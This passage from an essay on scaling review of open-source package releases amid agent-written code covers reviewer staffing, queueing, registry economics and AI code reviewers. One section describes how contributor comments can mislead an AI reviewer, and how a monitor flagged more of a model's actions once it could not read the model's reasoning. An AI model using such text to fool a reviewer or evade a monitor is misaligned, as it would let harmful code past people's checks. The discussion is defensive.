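| Compare a hash or verify a signature | Under a second | None, unless it fails |
| Make the release wait | None | None, unless somebody asks for an exception |
| Scan for malware | Usually about five minutes on npm | Doubtful cases only |
| Rebuild and compare | Often a few minutes | 30 to 60 minutes to explain a mismatch |
| Have an AI model review the changes | Minutes, plus the price of running the model | Time to look into each alarm |
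| Have an expert read the changes | None | Hours |

An automatic check can handle many releases only if it rarely needs a person. Suppose a distributor rebuilds 10,000 releases a year, and somebody spends 45 minutes on each mismatch. A mismatch rate of 3 per cent, close to Debian's, would take 225 hours of work a year. A rate of 50 per cent would take 3,750 hours, or more than two full-time jobs. Debian's long effort to make its builds reproducible therefore also saves its people time on every later release.

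### How many readers would it take?

Suppose a distributor wants an expert to read every release of 1,000 critical packages. Each package makes 10 releases a year, each release takes 4 hours to read, and a full-time reviewer works 1,600 hours a year. These figures are invented, but they give a sense of scale:

1,000 × 10 × 4 = 40,000 hours a year

40,000 / 1,600 = 25 reviewers

Twenty-five people is not many for code that runs on a large share of the world's computers. Now suppose that agents triple the number of releases and double the time it takes to read each one:

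1,000 × 30 × 8 = 240,000 hours a year

240,000 / 1,600 = 150 reviewers

The doubled reading time is plausible because commits by the agent OpenHands added nearly twice as many lines as people's commits did. The two increases multiply, so the distributor needs six times as many reviewers.

If the distributor keeps only 25 reviewers, they get through 40,000 of the 240,000 hours of work each year, and the backlog grows by 200,000 hours a year. A release that joins the queue after one year would wait five years, and one that joins after two years would wait ten. Overtime helps only if it raises capacity above the rate of new work. The reviewers would probably start to skim long before the queue got that long, and the distributor's records would still show that somebody had approved each release.

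Even 25 reviewers are too few for the original workload, because releases don't arrive evenly. A reviewer who has nothing to do in a quiet week can't save those hours for a busy one. For a single reviewer, with releases that arrive at random and vary in length, a standard formula gives the average wait before she starts reading:

average wait = average reading time × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the fraction of the reviewer's time that the work needs. With an average reading time of 4 hours, the wait is 16 working hours when ρ is 0.8, 76 hours when it is 0.95 and 396 hours when it is 0.99. At ρ = 1, the wait grows without limit. A team that shares one queue has shorter waits, but its queue also grows without limit at ρ = 1, which is the level for 25 reviewers with 40,000 hours of work. With 30 reviewers, ρ would be about 0.83. A distributor that holds releases until somebody has read them therefore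 has to pay reviewers for some idle time.

Reviewers at the point of distribution could save hours by not rereading code that an independent person has already reviewed upstream. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked agents' pull requests in public GitHub projects. In mid-2025, projects merged more than half of them without human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14 per cent, roughly the same as for people's pull requests.

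This is encouraging, but in 40.1 per cent of cases the only person who examined the agent's work was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues point out that agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if he doesn't. A distributor shouldn't count him, for the same reason that it wouldn't let Pleat's publisher choose her own reviewer. It could therefore skip fewer releases than the 14 per cent suggests.

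### New packages and old ones

The tripling of releases is an assumption, but the number of new packages has clearly grown. *AI Has Taken Over Open Source* (Staltz, 2026) reports that developers were adding about 40,000 packages a month to npm in the second half of 2025 and about 100,000 a month by May 2026. The data come from Staltz's employer, Socket, which sells package scanning.

To estimate how many packages were written with AI, Staltz looked for em dashes in their introductory files, because AI tools often use them. The share of packages with at least one rose from about 5 to about 30 per cent. Their number rose from 2,000 a month to 30,000, which accounts for nearly half of the total growth. The test is crude, since a person may write a package and have a model describe it, and a model can write without em dashes. Developers are also creating more packages that people download. They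 created up to 3,000 with at least 100 downloads a week in a typical month of mid-2025, and more than 10,000 in a month of 2026, although some may have inflated their download counts.

PyPI has grown similarly. It added 130,000 packages in 2025, about 360 a day, and was adding nearly 900 a day in 2026, according to OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026).

Release rates look steadier among established packages. *So where are all the AI apps?* (Gallagher and Dimmendaal, 2026) examined the 15,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI. Among the more popular half, packages unrelated to AI stayed at a median of about ten releases a year, while those about AI reached 21 to 26. Packages of every age group still made fewer releases as they got older, as they had before ChatGPT.

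If this pattern holds, distributors of critical components face much less of the increase in agent-written code than maintainers do. But Gallagher and Dimmendaal published on 12 March 2026 and chose their packages from a December 2025 list, so their analysis largely predates the steep rise in AI-marked commits to critical packages. In April they added that PyPI had gained over 25,000 packages in March, nearly double the figure for March 2025, but they did not update the release rates. A median can also hide a few packages with very frequent releases.

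*575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026) describes how one maintainer on CPAN, the Perl registry, used AI to make 575 pull requests and 58 releases in three weeks, fixing memory leaks and security holes. If reading each release took 4 hours, reading all 58 would take 232 hours, enough to occupy nearly two people full-time for those three weeks. The maintainer reviewed every pull request and still had to deal with regressions, where code that had worked stopped working.

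Agent-written code has reached the Linux kernel, one of the most critical pieces of software. The first test version of Linux 7.4 was the largest in the kernel's history, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). The second was also large, partly because it included fixes for bugs that AI had found. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, passed on a developer's report that fixes in one area of the kernel now arrive faster than new bug reports. He thought most other areas had not reached that point. That same week, kernel developer Lorenzo Stoakes stopped reviewing patches outside the areas he maintains because he could not keep up with the AI-generated ones, which had gone from arriving about once a week to making up half of what he saw in review.

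Debian's packagers don't have to read the patches that kernel maintainers reject, which is the main reason a distributor's load grows more slowly than a maintainer's. But the reading can still increase when the number of releases stays the same, if each release contains more changes. Ten releases of Pleat with 2,000 new lines each would take far longer to review than ten with four new lines each, so a distributor would do better to plan staffing by changed lines than by releases.

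Few new packages are critical, so they mostly add work for a registry's automatic scanners. But a new package may now become critical faster than it used to. Staltz notes that Google searches for the React date picker, a common web component, have fallen by about 80 per cent while downloads of the leading package keep rising. He infers that AI tools now choose the packages. If many copies of the same model recommend the same new package, it could become critical before anyone has listed it as such.

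### What AI reviewers catch

Three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation's survey already use AI to help vet contributions. Gushchin and Brewer (2026) write in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* that code review, not code generation, has always limited the speed of large open-source projects. Sashiko reviews patches sent to the Linux kernel's mailing lists.

*The Sashiko patch-review system*, a notice of the system's launch in March 2026, reports a test on 1,000 recent kernel bugs that developers later found and fixed. Sashiko, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 53 per cent of them. Human reviewers had missed all 1,000, so the result shows that AI review can catch bugs that human review misses. The test can't establish whether Sashiko is better than human reviewers, because it left out the bugs they had caught. Stronger models have appeared since,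 so the 53 per cent figure is probably out of date.

Every patch in the test contained a bug, so it did not measure false alarms. Kernel developers have argued about these. *What’s Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, recounts that Andrew Morton wanted to make Sashiko a compulsory part of memory-management work because about 60 per cent of its reviews found real bugs. Stoakes objected that the figure counted reviews, not individual comments.

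The share of reviews that find a real bug can be much higher than the share of comments that are right. Suppose Sashiko reviews ten patches and makes three comments on each, and six of the reviews each identify one real bug. Then 60 per cent of the reviews find a bug, but a maintainer has to check all 30 comments, of which only 6, or 20 per cent, are right.

In a March message, Stoakes said Sashiko was premature for memory management until its false alarms came down, though he was already checking its results himself. The developers of ext4, a widely used Linux file system, first had Sashiko send its reviews only to the patch's author and the maintainer. By May, they found false alarms rare enough to want the reviews on their public list, according to a message on the kernel mailing list. The two groups may have reached different conclusions because their code differs or because one tolerates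 more false alarms.

Jakub Kicinski, who helps maintain the kernel's networking code, runs several leading models on each patch to weed out findings that one of them has invented. Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that he has secured a budget for this, which covers Meta's models.

The budget matters because AI review costs money. Conffab's *Google Engineers Launch “Sashiko” For Agentic AI Code Review* (2026) reproduces the result for one patch, for which the model read about 1.8 million *tokens* (word fragments) and wrote about 2,500. At an illustrative $2 per million tokens, reading them costs $3.60. If each of the 10,000 critical releases contained ten such patches, reviewing them all would cost $360,000 a year. Experts at $100 an hour would cost $4 million.

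A registry could not afford to check every release this way. At 30,000 releases a day, the checks would cost about $39 million a year even if each release contained only one patch. The registry would need to either limit the checks to a list of critical packages or screen releases with a cheaper check first.

Helsing, a defence technology company, uses a cheaper first pass to vet the packages its own engineers want. Helsing's *AI-assisted vetting of software packages* describes the process:

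1. A small model trained on malware samples scans each package.
2. If it finds something, a large language model examines the files.
3. If both consider the package malicious, a security engineer takes over.
4. An AI agent gathers background for the engineer, such as how popular and well maintained the package is.
5. The engineer decides.

Helsing sets its language models to flag too much rather than too little, and relies on the engineer to dismiss false alarms. It found that smaller general-purpose models of the time, such as Gemma 3, raised too many false alarms. The system has caught packages that sent usage data to outside servers, downloaded code from elsewhere or had names suspiciously similar to those of other packages. Helsing does not publish how much malware the system catches or misses. The large model examines only the packages that the small one flags, so a better large model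 wouldn't catch what the small one missed.

Like npm's malware scanner, Helsing's process would probably miss the dropped length check in Pleat. A system like Sashiko is more suitable because it looks for bugs in changes. If it flagged the deleted line within minutes, an expert could quickly confirm the problem without having to find it herself. She would save less time on a release with no alarms, since she couldn't assume that the AI reviewer had found everything.

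Anthropic's developers have gone further in replacing human reading of code. Claude writes about 90 per cent of Claude Code's code, and one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) explains that the team looks for the least human review time that doesn't increase reverts or incidents.

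That target is sensible for ordinary bugs in a product that its makers can repair quickly. It suits a critical library much less well, because neither measure would reveal an unnoticed backdoor.

### When the author and the reviewer fail together

Text that the contributor wrote, including code comments and the description of the change, can mislead an AI reviewer. Anthropic's monitor, for example, flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions once it could no longer read the model's reasoning. A distributor can withhold the description from the reviewer, but the reviewer still has to read the code.

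The reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code. If a model removed Pleat's length check because it misunderstood what the line was for, a second copy of that model could easily accept the change for the same reason.

Sashiko found 53 per cent of the bugs in its test and missed 47 per cent. If a second reviewer with the same detection rate failed independently, together they would miss about 22 per cent (0.47 × 0.47). If the two had exactly the same blind spots, they would still miss 47 per cent, and the second review would add cost without catching more bugs. Models from different companies are likely to fall somewhere in between, since they learn partly from the same public code. Kicinski's use of several models should reduce invented findings, but how many more real bugs it catches depends on how much their blind spots differ.

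A different kind of check may therefore add more than another model. The fuzzing that exposed Pleat's flaw runs the program, so persuasive comments in the code don't affect it. For a critical package, a distributor could let an AI reviewer block a release but not approve one on its own. False alarms would then take up some of an expert's time, but a misled model couldn't let a harmful release through by itself.

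### Agents that package and patch

Distributors can also give agents some of their routine work. The agent that Solarin and colleagues used to diagnose mismatched builds did much of what a packager does when a recipe breaks. Agents write security fixes too. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* that Google's CodeMender contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025.

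Suppose Debian's stable release carries Pleat 1.9, and the fix in version 2.4.1 doesn't apply to the older code. An agent could rewrite it for 1.9 in a few minutes. Pleat's maintainer would never have seen the new code, and it would go straight to people who chose the stable release to avoid surprises. A packager should read it as carefully as a stranger's contribution. Debian already expects her to understand and test such work under its August resolution, so she would still have to review the fix even if an agent wrote it.

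Agents also don't remove the delays in a chain of packages like taladar's. As Zorz points out, each component needs its own patch and release in sequence. Even if an agent wrote all the patches in the first hour, a fix for Pleat would still have to pass each review in turn before it reached the backup company.

### Seven people and a registry

Michael Winser co-founded Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that pays for security work on open-source software. *The terrible economics of package registries and how to fix them*, his talk at the FOSDEM conference in early 2026, gave figures for one registry, apparently crates.io, that seven people run. Alpha-Omega helps to pay two of them, and the rest are volunteers. Winser said that about 25 to 30 people run all the main registries. Reviewing 1,000 critical packages would by itself require roughly that many people.

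In Slashdot's *Open Source Registries Don't Have Enough Money To Implement Basic Security*, Winser estimates that a major registry might cost $5 million to $8 million a year to run. The $4 million for expert readers would be at least half of that budget, and six times the work would cost $24 million.

Package registries spend the most on bandwidth, storage, computing and dealing with malware, according to Alpha-Omega's *The Economics of Package Registries and Why It Matters*. Machine Herald's *npm, PyPI, and Crates.io Cannot Afford Basic Security*, an AI-written summary of a report in The Register, puts malware at 12 per cent of spending and new features at 2 per cent. Both figures are best treated as approximate.

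Companies donate much of the infrastructure. PyPI would pay about $1.8 million a month for bandwidth if Fastly didn't provide it, according to Slashdot. That is nearly $22 million a year, about five times the 2023 income of the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI. *Open Source Package Ecosystem*, a page of data on Winser's website, lists that income as $4.4 million.

The registries lack money to hire people who would build better security. Winser insisted in his talk that bandwidth is not the problem, since PyPI pays nothing for it, but donated bandwidth can't be turned into salaries. Much of the security work depends on grants. Alpha-Omega has awarded more than $20 million since 2022, with money from Amazon, Citi, Google and Microsoft, which could stop giving in any year. Winser said that Alpha-Omega sets aside two years' money for each job it funds, so that people don't lose their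 jobs immediately if the funding stops.

Other parts of open source have much more money. Zorz reports that the Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many widely used projects, took in $2.4 million. An organisation's funding evidently depends on more than how many people use its software.

In May 2026, a group of registries and foundations announced the Sustaining Package Registries Working Group, which the Linux Foundation hosts. Its members include the organisations behind PyPI, crates.io, RubyGems, Maven Central and Packagist, but OpenSSF's published list does not include GitHub, which runs npm. The group wants companies to pay and individuals to keep free access. It also aims to share security practices and find funding models that are legally possible and don't split communities, according to Slashdot's *Open Source Registries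 Join Linux Foundation Working Group to Address Machine-Generated Traffic*. It did not announce a common price or a plan to pay people to read code.

### Fees, limits, shared reading and fewer dependencies

The sums are small compared with how much companies use registries. OpenSSF expects more than 10 trillion downloads in 2026, so $4 million for reviewers would come to 40 cents per million downloads. Collecting the money is harder, because people can copy open-source software freely. The table lists the ways of charging that Winser discussed and the problems he expects.

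| Who or what pays | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Each download | Companies keep their own copies and download less |
| Subscribers | People share accounts and pass packages on |
| Publishers | Some set up their own registries and run them badly |
| Companies that want extra features | Useful, but few have asked to pay so far |
| Advertisers | Users and maintainers would hate it |

A reader commenting on the Slashdot story about the working group suggested slowing free downloads and charging €1 per 1,000 for reliable access. If one download in a thousand were paid, this would raise €10 million a year. But a company that keeps its own copies would hardly need to pay, and Winser thinks all companies should keep copies anyway for safety.

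Extra features seem the most promising source of income, because only the registry can offer some of them. For example, a company may want a guarantee that departing employees don't keep control of its packages, which only the registry can give. Winser says that Alpha-Omega is working on such features. The income might still fall well short of what expert reading costs.

Limits on automated use are cheaper to introduce. Winser mentioned companies that published every change to Maven Central, up to a thousand times a day. They stopped after a phone call from Brian Fox of Sonatype, which runs the registry. Maven Central also limits heavy downloading, because 1 per cent of internet addresses accounted for 83 per cent of its bandwidth, according to *Open Source Package Ecosystem*.

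A cap on releases would protect a registry's computers and scanners, but not necessarily its users. A limit of ten releases a day per package would not have affected the TanStack attack, in which the attackers published two versions of each package. It could also delay a maintainer who has to correct a faulty fix several times in one afternoon.

For critical packages, the distributor could limit the releases it serves instead of those it accepts. If Pleat made 30 releases a year, npm or Debian could serve every third one and have an expert read the combined changes since the last one served. She wouldn't have to read code added and then removed between served releases, and would have to refamiliarise herself with Pleat ten times a year instead of 30. Urgent fixes would still need a quick review, as they would under any waiting period.

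Sharing reviews through tools such as cargo-vet stops companies from repeating one another's work. It does not reduce the 40,000 hours, which are already based on one reading of each release, but it lets companies divide them. If 200 companies each contributed 200 hours a year, or about an eighth of one employee's time, they would cover the total. They would have to agree on who reads what, since otherwise they would probably all start with the same well-known packages.

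Using fewer dependencies leaves each company with less code to read or pay someone else to read. The backup company could ask an agent to write a ten-line function instead of installing a package that contains one. It would then be safe from a hijacked release of that package, but only its own developers would ever read the replacement. That tradeoff is worthwhile for ten simple lines but would not be for Pleat, because a decompression routine that an agent wrote for one company would have just as many places to forget a length check and no other users who might notice the mistake.
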